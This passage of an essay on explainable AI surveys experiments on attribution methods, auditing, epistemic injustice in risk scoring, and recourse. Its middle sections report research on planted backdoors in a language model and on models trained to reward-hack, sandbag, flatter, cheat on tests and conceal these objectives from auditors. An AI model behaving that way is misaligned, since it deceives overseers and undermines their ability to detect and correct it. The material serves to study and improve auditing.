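Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They planted four bugs in image classifiers and tried 15 feature attribution methods on them. Each method draws a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the output.

- Spurious correlation: every bird in the training photographs appeared against sky, and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of sky and bamboo, with no animals in them, with 97% accuracy. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the background.
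- Wrong labels: 10% of the training images had the wrong label. A mislabelled image's heatmap looked much the same as it did when the model had trained on the correct label, so it was no help in finding the error.
- Reset weights: random numbers replaced the model's trained weights, one layer at a time from the top. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, kept drawing almost the same heatmap.
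- Unfamiliar inputs: a model trained on handwritten digits, for example, received pictures of clothes. Some of the heatmaps looked like those from a model trained on clothes, although most methods ranked the pixels in an almost unrelated order.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. Median ratings were 3 or 4 for the sound model, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the model with wrong labels.

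So people were firmest in rejecting a model whose bug the heatmaps could not show. Most said they rejected it because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may depend on the task, because people already know what dogs look like. A loan officer, by contrast, can't tell by looking at our applicant whether she would have repaid.

### Errors that nobody suspects

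The researchers knew that the background was the problem, but an engineer checking a real model usually doesn't know what to look for. A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), describes a hypothetical engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images.

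The researchers planted three such signals in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blur, which is hard to see. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model.

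The engineer's task is even harder if none of her images contains the tag. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced clearly different heatmaps for the faulty model and a sound one, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical. But the engineer can't make that comparison because she has only the faulty model.

In a second experiment, 200 people used heatmaps, influential training examples, a concept method or no explanation to rate models. A concept method measures how much the output depends on something the user names in advance, such as "hospital tag". Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Without an explanation, the faulty model's median rating was 4 out of 5. Each kind of explanation lowered it to 3, which suggests that participants doubted the model but did not reject it. The rating fell to 2 only among people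 who received the warning and used the concept method.

Recent tests confirm that attributions can find a visible or audible clue when researchers know where it is. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions in speech. The attributions located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the example shown, attributions for a model trained without the added coughs also gave the cough some importance, perhaps because unfamiliar sounds slightly affect that model. A highlighted cough is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut.

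One way to look for unsuspected clues is to group the heatmaps of many images by similarity. If a model recognises some zeros by their shape and others by their red colour, for example, the two strategies form separate clusters. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this method works poorly when the clue is complex, such as a person's gender as a clue to hair colour, or when few images break the pattern. In most of their data sets, the smallest groups of exceptions had 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss the shortcut too, because a model that uses it gets nearly all the validation images right.

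Delzer and Bender also tested a method that uses counterfactual images to repair models. It searches for a small change to an image that reverses the model's output, and a person or a reliable model then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If making a watermark bolder changes the output from "not smiling" to "smiling", the correct label is still "not smiling", so the method adds the altered image to the training data with that label. This was the most consistently effective of the five repair methods they compared. Unlike a concept method, it doesn't require anyone to suspect the watermark first, because the search determines what to change. However, the experiment measured how well the repaired models performed, not how often people spot a fault by looking at counterfactuals.

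### Wrong labels and planted triggers

Heatmaps show which parts of an image a model relies on, so they miss wrong labels in the training data. Tracing outputs to training examples is better suited to finding them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) changed 10% of a data set's labels and ranked the examples by how much training on each one helps the model predict that same example. Wrongly labeled examples tend to rank highly because nothing else in the data supports their labels, so the model has to learn each one as an exception.

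Another approach starts from a small set of examples with verified labels and looks for training data that makes the model worse at predicting them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* on 45,000 images, 20% of which had wrong labels. They used several methods, including TracIn, which compares examples' gradients at different points during training. The results depended on which output they chose to explain.

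When TracIn explained the model's loss, 54% of the tenth of images it ranked highest had wrong labels. When it explained the model's raw output for the correct label, 83% did. Removing those images and retraining improved accuracy by 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points respectively. But the same switch lowered another method's figure from 65% to 49%, so no single choice of output was best for every method.

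The choice of which output to explain mattered even more for a language model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on science questions with written explanations. Some training examples had a wrong answer, and others had an explanation that didn't match the question. Methods that targeted the model's answer were good at finding wrong answers, scoring 0.64 to 0.94 out of 1. Methods that targeted its explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13 on that task but were better at finding mismatched explanations. An engineer who targets the wrong output could miss the errors and conclude that the data is clean.

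They also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. The model learned to give a chosen wrong answer when the trigger appeared in certain contexts, and did so 81% of the time. Other training examples contained the trigger but had correct answers, so searching for the trigger would not have been enough to identify the harmful examples.

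With the right choice of output, 95% of the examples that TracIn ranked in the top 5% were harmful, compared with 11% for a random selection. Removing the top 10% and retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little effect on the model's other answers. This is strong evidence that those examples caused the behaviour. The three other gradient-based methods did much worse, with at most 32% harmful examples in their top 5%. All of these methods need an example of the bad behaviour to trace, so they can explain a backdoor only after someone has noticed it.

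### Hidden objectives

Auditors looking for behaviour that nobody has noticed have to investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. In the 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in ways its developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it. Another 2025 study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used models that deliberately underperform. Auditors could not identify these models from their outputs alone.

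Such games are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety.

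They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. Then they trained each version not to confess, again in two ways. One used only examples of evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models.

The investigator was Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right, which is a generous standard. The table shows its success rate with some of the tools.

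| Extra tool | What the tool examines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | Internal activity | 22.3% |

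The five tools that used internal activity helped most on models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations and the same method, they raised it by less than one percentage point. When training had penalised confessions, the tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

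The best tool also depended on the behaviour. Chatting was enough to find flattery, because the flattery appeared in ordinary replies. But chatting succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled parts, raised this to 8. An activation oracle, which describes activations in words, raised it to 14, and two of the output tools raised it to 15.

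Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped to find it. But when another tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

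These scores measure both how informative each tool was and how well the investigator used it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might follow up clues better and be harder to mislead, so the low scores for internal tools may not last.

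The way researchers plant a behaviour can also distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. One method they tested translates a model's intermediate activations directly into likely words. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, this method revealed the quirk more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore do badly in a test partly because planting the behaviour had damaged the test model.

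Planted behaviours can also be unrealistically easy to find. Training on documents left traces in some models' activations that pointed to the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The AuditBench percentages are therefore better for comparing tools on similar models than for predicting how often audits of commercial models would succeed.

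### Asking the model

The simplest way to look for a hidden objective is to ask the model. Researchers can check its answer if they planted the preferences themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different factors when making choices, then asked them what weights they used. Their reports correlated meaningfully with the weights that guided their choices. Copies without this training could not guess those weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models were reporting something they had learned, not just making a reasonable guess.

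Many of the AuditBench models also confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A confession is therefore more informative than a denial, because a model may deny having a hidden objective whether or not it has one. But confessions still need checking, as the false ones from the honesty tool show.

Counterfactuals can expose a false report without access to the model's internal activity, as when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women in GPT-5.2's dilemma. Planted hints can do the same for reasoning traces. Both tests depend on the researcher choosing a detail that matters.

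### When an explanation hides a mistake

Even a completely accurate explanation can make people worse at noticing errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. The models used either two or eight features, but everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

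A model that priced apartments added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the result. The same effect appeared in a second experiment with lower prices and 750 new participants. The effect was weaker for a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms.

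People who saw the calculation for the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. They understood the model but still failed to correct its errors, so testing only their understanding would not have revealed the problem.

This probably happened because the calculation drew people's attention away from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its calculation corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and showing them the calculation then did almost no harm.

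A loan officer who is shown the scoring rule may check that 80 − 20 − 30 is 30 without asking whether the applicant really owes £20,000. The bank could take the same precautions, asking officers to review the file before they see the score and highlighting any entry that doesn't match its other records.

Technical measures of quality may not predict these effects. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that none of the faithfulness measures it examined predicted when attribution methods would help people in practice. Measures of how complex a heatmap looks seemed better at predicting when an explanation would fail.

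### Matching errors to explanations

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. E marks entries based on at least one experiment, and A marks entries based on argument, sometimes with a real example. An E doesn't mean the method works on every model. "Inputs" covers recorded values, feature attributions and training examples, and "Development" covers how people built the model and chose to use it.

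Of the experiments listed here, the fewest concern wrong records and badly chosen targets. In both cases the model may work exactly as designed, so evidence of the mistake has to come from outside it. Someone has to know what the applicant actually owes, or ask whether cost is a good measure of need, as with the American health-care algorithm.

| Error | Inputs | Output | Inside the model | Development | Counterfactual |
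|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Yes, if the reader knows the facts (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | Shows whether a suspected error mattered (A) |
| Mislabelled training data | Heatmaps: no (E). Training examples: often (E) | Yes, if people can see that predictions are wrong (E) | Unlikely (A) | Perhaps, from labelling records (A) | Shows odd behaviour but not its cause (A) |
| Spurious correlation | Yes, if the clue is visible and suspected (E) | Not if the test data has the same pattern (A) | Yes, if someone names a visible clue in advance (E) | Perhaps, from records of the data's origin (A) | Yes, if changing only the clue changes the output (E) |
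| Badly chosen prediction target | No (A) | Only by comparison with the real goal (A) | No (A) | Yes (E) | No (A) |
| Badly set threshold | No, if attributions explain only the score (E) | Shows the threshold but not whether it is sensible (A) | No (A) | Yes, if records give the reason for it (A) | Shows what would cross it but not whether it is sensible (E) |
| False self-report | Perhaps, if attributions contradict it (A) | Not from the report alone (A) | Sometimes (E) | Yes, if developers know what they trained in (E) | Yes, if the change tests the stated reason (E) |
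| Hidden objective | Training examples can explain a known backdoor (E) | Sometimes, especially with many varied prompts (E) | Sometimes (E) | Perhaps, from training records (A) | Yes, once someone guesses what triggers the behaviour (E) |

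## Whose knowledge each kind of explanation relies on

If the bank shows the applicant a file that lists a debt of £20,000, she can see immediately that the figure is wrong. The engineer who built the model can't, because he knows how the model works but not what she owes. Every kind of explanation depends in this way on what its reader already knows:

| Explanation | What the reader needs to know | Who usually knows it |
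|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the recorded facts are true | The applicant |
| Output | What the score is for and what follows from it | Loan officers |
| Mechanism | How such models work, and how to test a claim about one | Engineers |
| Development and use | What the bank does in practice, and what its labels stand for | Staff, and auditors who can see the records |
| Counterfactual, used as advice | Whether the change is feasible, and what else it would affect | The applicant |

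Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort people by how much they know about the field where the AI is used and about the technology. Developers know the technology, operators such as doctors and bankers know the field, and auditors know something of both. Decision subjects, such as patients and bank customers, know little about either. Dhar and colleagues recommend tracing a model's internal circuits for developers, and counterfactuals for the other three groups.

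This is sensible advice about what people can follow, but the ranking leaves out what the applicant knows. She knows better than anyone at the bank what she owes, whether she could get a better-paid job, and what she would have to give up to do it. A bank that sees her only as someone who knows little will simplify its explanations, but it should also ask her whether her file is correct.

People with different backgrounds can also read the same explanation differently. In a case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), people with technical knowledge of computing differed from others in how understandable they found explanations and how confident they felt. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier research that linked gender and education to people's trust and the explanations they preferred. Both findings concern how people felt about explanations, which may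 not match how well they understood them. The judges who set aside counterfactuals about defendants are a clearer example of how training changes people's use of an explanation, although that study had no comparison group.

Culture might matter too, especially if language models write the explanations. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) argues that these models suppress differences in how cultures understand the world, and could gradually erode non-Western concepts. For example, an applicant might regard the money she sends her relatives as a duty, while a bank's chatbot calls it "discretionary spending". Mollema's argument is philosophical, and it would take experiments in several cultures to find out how often this happens and whether it misleads anyone.

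### Being disbelieved and lacking the words

Knowing something relevant doesn't help the applicant if nobody believes her or if she can't explain it in words others understand. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, and she distinguishes two forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice about their social identity. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses a woman's account of her symptoms because he thinks women tend to complain.

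Hermeneutical injustice occurs when society lacks the concepts people need to understand or communicate an important experience, and this puts them at an unfair disadvantage. Fricker's example is postpartum depression. Before medicine recognised it as an illness, women who had it often felt ashamed because they thought they were failing as mothers, and their doctors didn't understand the symptoms either.

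### A risk score against a patient's word

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) argues that software can cause such injustices. It examines NarxCare, a commercial system that uses prescription records to estimate patients' risk of harm from opioids. More than 20 US states have built NarxCare into their prescription-monitoring databases.

A woman called Kathryn went to hospital with severe pain from endometriosis. The staff gave her opioids, but a few days later they sent her home, still unwell, without explaining why. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her. She had a high risk score, although she had never misused drugs. She eventually worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had raised it, but she couldn't get her record cleared.

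Pozzi argues that doctors treat these scores as "markers of trustworthiness" and use them to decide whether to believe a patient. This matters most for chronic pain, where the patient's account may be the only evidence. NarxCare's maker, Bamboo Health, says its scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to high-scoring patients risks a reputation as an overprescriber and could lose their licence. In interviews that Pozzi cites, one clinician tried to hide the monitoring reports from patients, and another used them to confront patients who seemed to be lying.

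Pozzi also thinks that Kathryn suffered hermeneutical injustice, for three reasons:

1. The system effectively decides what "high risk of misuse" means, and neither patients nor doctors can correct it.
2. This makes it harder for them to understand what is happening and to talk about it.
3. The people who lose most are those whose accounts already count for less, such as patients with a history of addiction.

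These points describe a serious problem, but most of it seems better called testimonial injustice. Once Kathryn had traced her score to her pets' medicines, she had all the concepts she needed, but she lacked someone who would accept her explanation and act on it. Glenn Rodríguez had the same difficulty with his COMPAS score, even after a rehabilitation coordinator agreed that the answer should change.

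Documentation that Bamboo Health released in September 2023 describes NarxCare as a basic logistic regression, so Pozzi's description of it as a black box that may change its own rules as it learns is now out of date. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the model from that documentation, using features such as opioid doses and the number of prescribers. Bamboo Health had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of people flagged as high-risk had the predicted outcome, but the rebuilt models reached only 0.01 to 0.32.

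This shows that a published description of a model may not be enough for outsiders to check its accuracy. It doesn't prove that NarxCare's scores are wrong, because the company trained its model to predict overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to predict treatment for opioid addiction or diagnoses of opioid-related harm. Independent evidence is scarce in this field. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* notes that few systems for estimating overdose risk have been through validation, and *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* concludes that the clinical impact of tools like NarxCare remains unclear.

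### Whether the evidence shows injustice

In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) accepts that prejudice exists in medicine and that AI could make it worse, but argues that critics often assume prejudice without demonstrating it. A doctor who believes a score over a patient may simply trust computers too much, which could be a bad mistake without being an injustice in Fricker's sense.

It can also be right to give someone's opinion little weight. Hummel borrows an example from the philosopher Morten Byskov, who points out that airline passengers care deeply about flying safely, but few know how to fly a plane. Ignoring their advice on how to fly it does them no injustice. Relying on a score might be reasonable in the same way if it predicted addiction better than patients and doctors could. Hummel adds that even an epistemic injustice could in principle be acceptable if other considerations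 outweighed it.

Hummel proposes first asking how medicine should define the problem, such as whether the goal is fewer opioid prescriptions or less suffering. Whether a tool solves that problem better than the human judgement it would replace is a separate question. Patients' experience may be essential to defining the problem even when an algorithm is better at solving it.

Despite these doubts, Hummel considers NarxCare a real case of epistemic injustice because of its inaccuracy. In one validation study, patients whom one of its measures had wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This is good evidence that doctors lost relevant information when they relied on the score. But it doesn't show that prejudice was the cause, and Hummel asks other critics for evidence of prejudice.

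A score that is accurate in general could still be wrong about Kathryn, who would know that some of the prescriptions in her record were for animals. An algorithm may estimate the risk of addiction from a given record better than she can, but she knows more about what the record means.

Hummel also concedes that demanding evidence can be unjust. People with fibromyalgia have symptoms that established tests don't detect, so a doctor who accepts only test results would exclude the main evidence these patients can offer.

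### Why technical experts may miss a bias

People who check models for bias also need knowledge that may belong to someone else. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, argue that specialists in XAI can't reliably detect bias by themselves. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some properties depend so much on context that detecting them requires a lot of background knowledge. Anyone can see that a shape has three sides, but to recognise a king you need to know about his kingdom.
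2. Being a particular kind of bias is a property of this sort. Two models could apply the same mathematical penalty, one for being a woman and the other for lacking experience. In the United States, a zip code can stand in for race, but someone who doesn't know about housing segregation could easily miss this.
3. Technical experts who work alone won't always have the knowledge they need. Every XAI method simplifies the model, and experts' own assumptions influence which simplifications they choose. The people a bias harms may know more about it, but epistemic injustice often keeps their knowledge from reaching the experts.
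4. Leaving the job to technical experts alone is therefore not a reliable way to detect bias.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with invented data about 120 job applicants. A neural network learned to reject all ten Black women, compared with 72% of applicants overall, although their average qualifications were the same as those of the other groups. When the researchers averaged the sizes of the SHAP values across all applicants, relevant experience and willingness to work night shifts seemed to matter most, and race and gender little. A team that looked only at these averages would probably have approved the model.

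The averages were misleading because the bias affected so few people. If race had an attribution of 0.6 for each of the ten Black women and 0.05 for each of the other 110 people, the average would be about 0.1. When Huang and colleagues averaged the values for Black women separately, race and gender became much more prominent.

Even those averages can't prove that the combination of race and gender caused the rejections, because SHAP gives each feature its own number. A counterfactual test can already confirm this, although Huang and colleagues think it would require a new method that changes both features as a unit. The team could change both entries in a rejected woman's file, run the model again, and compare the result with the result of changing only one.

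Counting rejections would also have raised suspicion, but only if someone had thought to count Black women separately. If every applicant had a 72% chance of rejection, all ten Black women would be rejected only about 4% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe a real case in which General Motors dismissed every Black woman at its St Louis assembly plant in 1974. The judge rejected a claim of discrimination because the company still employed white women and Black men. This may be an example of what Mollema, following other philosophers, calls contributory injustice, in which people refuse to use the concepts they need to understand what someone is telling them.

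The argument makes a good case that experts need outside knowledge, but not that the affected people must take part in person. In the example, the team finds the bias after learning about intersectionality, the theory of how identities such as race and gender combine, without consulting any Black women. Huang and colleagues recommend involving a wide range of people and using several XAI methods, but they don't test whether participation helps. A fair test would give the same models to two teams, only one of which included people from the affected groups, and count the biases each team found. Participation seems most likely to help with biases that nobody has written about yet, since experts can't learn about those by reading.

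### Concepts chosen by the user

Most XAI methods also decide which words an explanation can use. A heatmap can highlight pixels, for example, but it can't tell a doctor whether a model relied on a particular symptom. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users supply their own concepts. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works like this for stripes and zebras:

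1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. A simple classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from the model's activations. This gives a direction, v, that points towards "striped".
3. For each zebra photo x, the researchers calculate S(x) = ∇h(x) · v. Here h is the model's output for "zebra", and ∇h is its slope with respect to the activations. S(x) is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the output.
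4. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. If this is true of 80 photos out of 100, the score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures produces some direction, even a meaningless one. The researchers therefore repeat the process with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

In two widely used image models, TCAV confirmed that stripes mattered for identifying zebras and red for identifying fire engines. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the models to recognise gender. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define them.

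Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease. After seeing this, an eye doctor wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight in mild cases. She could suggest this because the explanation used terms from her profession.

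In another experiment, the researchers trained models on photographs with captions written on them, then tested them without captions to see how much they relied on the pictures. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more in only 52% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. But nobody asked these people to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment shows that the scores were accurate but not that people understand them better than heatmaps.

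Letting users choose the concepts has its own risks. When Kim and colleagues used pictures of chief executives to define the concept "CEO", the striped images closest to it were pinstripes, so the concept included how those executives dressed. Later research found that different example pictures can lead to inconsistent conclusions about the same model. TCAV also can't test a concept that nobody has thought of, which was the hiring team's problem.

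### Concepts taken from the model

A model may have useful concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself.

They started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in its activations that distinguished the chosen line from the others. They then tried to teach each resulting concept to an earlier version of the program. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

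Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
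|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then moved the bishop back to a safer square. The grandmaster had put the bishop on the safer square immediately, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the calculations.

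All four players improved, but each stage had only 12 or 16 puzzles per player, and the gains ranged from one extra correct answer to five. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed it in a new puzzle on the same concept. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the final stage. Schut and colleagues checked for this kind of general learning when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from those. The grandmasters had no such comparison group, so it is less certain that they learned the specific concepts.

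## How the choice of explanation assigns responsibility

Kathryn worked out why her opioid risk score was high, but she couldn't get anyone to clear her record. Finding a mistake is of little use unless someone is responsible for correcting it, and how an organisation explains a decision can influence whom people hold responsible.

"Responsible" has several meanings. Suppose a bank clerk enters a £20,000 debt in our applicant's file because he has opened the record of someone with the same name, and the bank's software doesn't show dates of birth.

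- Causing the outcome: the clerk's entry caused the refusal, because the bank would have approved her with the correct figure.
- Being blameworthy: the clerk may not deserve blame if he had no way to tell the records apart. A manager who ignored complaints about the software may deserve some.
- Being liable: the bank may have to compensate her even if nobody who works there did anything wrong. This depends on the law.
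- Being answerable: the head of lending may have to explain and justify how the bank handles records, although she never saw this file.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the person in charge must first answer for what she did by giving her reasons, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. This order suits loan decisions, because an applicant rarely knows enough to blame anyone before hearing the bank's reasons.

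### How advice can deflect responsibility

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object to recourse partly because they think it deflects responsibility from an institution to the person it has turned down. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A recourse explanation cites something the decision subject could change.
2. People take whatever an explanation cites as the place where change is due.
3. The fault may lie with the system or the institution instead.
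4. Recourse can therefore place responsibility on the wrong party.

They illustrate this with a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the building materials broke safety regulations. The tenants want to know why it spread. The landlord could truthfully reply that it would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next flats. But the answer would be absurd, because it gives them a task and leaves out the violation, which might entitle them to compensation.

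Similarly, when the bank says "Had you earned £10,000 more", it gives our applicant a task. If it said "We refused you because you are 65", the bank would have to explain why age counts at all, whether its reason was a good one, such as repayment records, or a bad one, such as its loan officers' old habits.

The loan case is more worrying in one respect, because the applicant may never find out about the age penalty, whereas the tenants will see through the landlord's reply as soon as they speak to the fire chief. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the target, such as credit or a university place. Advice on how to score 50 assumes that the bank should score people this way.

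Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes belongs with the applicant. If someone has defaulted on several loans, it is reasonable to tell them to improve their finances. The third step of the argument therefore needs checking case by case. The second step is a general claim about how people react. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh support it with examples, and researchers could test it by experiment.

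### What experiments show about blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments on blame with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read that a company's AI system had rejected Taylor's application for a job as a software developer. One group saw no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system had rejected Taylor for being a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, from 0 to 6.

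In the other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, a hospital's AI system classified Taylor as non-urgent despite symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure. Taylor then either received medication or died. Some of the discriminatory explanations in the third experiment were based on race but would have been lawful. The table shows the pattern across all three experiments.

| Difference between the stories | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the company or hospital |
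|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary explanation instead of none | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| A discriminatory explanation | No clear change | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| Taylor dies | Small increase | Small increase | Largest increase |

Lack of experience is a fact about Taylor that Taylor could change. If citing such a fact shifted responsibility to the applicant, we might expect people who read it to blame the company less than people who read no explanation. They didn't, which counts against the second step of the deflection argument.

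It doesn't refute that step, because the researchers didn't ask participants how much blame Taylor deserved, and the explanation didn't tell Taylor what to do. Participants were also judging a stranger's rejection, and someone who receives advice about her own life may react differently.

The results for discriminatory explanations support a weaker version of the argument. People blamed the developer and the company more when they learned that a decision depended on sex or race. A bank that says "Had you earned £10,000 more" instead of "You are 65" may avoid this extra blame, even if nobody thinks the refusal was the applicant's fault. The advice would protect the bank because nobody would know to ask about the age penalty.

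### Algorithms and applicants as scapegoats

An earlier paper had predicted a more direct conflict. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argued that explanations could create two kinds of scapegoat:

- The algorithm. People blame others for acting on bad reasons. A system that gives reasons for its decisions may look like something that can deserve blame, and so attract blame that belongs to its developers.
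- The decision subject. Counterfactual explanations promise people some control, and we usually hold people responsible for what they can control. If the applicant knew what to change and didn't change it, others may think that the next refusal is her own doing. Yet her control may be an illusion, because she may be unable to act on the explanation or may misunderstand it.

They also warned that developers could encourage both impressions on purpose.

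The 2023 experiments, by three of the same four researchers, did not support the prediction about algorithms. People blamed a system that gave an ordinary explanation about as much as one that gave none. Their blame depended most on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. People who thought it did also blamed the developer slightly more, so blaming the machine did not shift blame away from the developer.

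The experiments did not test the prediction about decision subjects, but even defenders of recourse see the danger. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, imagine someone whose eyesight is too poor for a career as a pilot, and whose only remedy is risky surgery. Suggesting the surgery implies that people who decline it "have only themselves to blame". The paper cites research that links such self-blame to deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide among middle-aged white Americans. That research does not establish how often advice from an algorithm causes self-blame.

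### The case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend recourse because people need to make long-term plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and she can't make a new one without knowing what would lead to a different decision.

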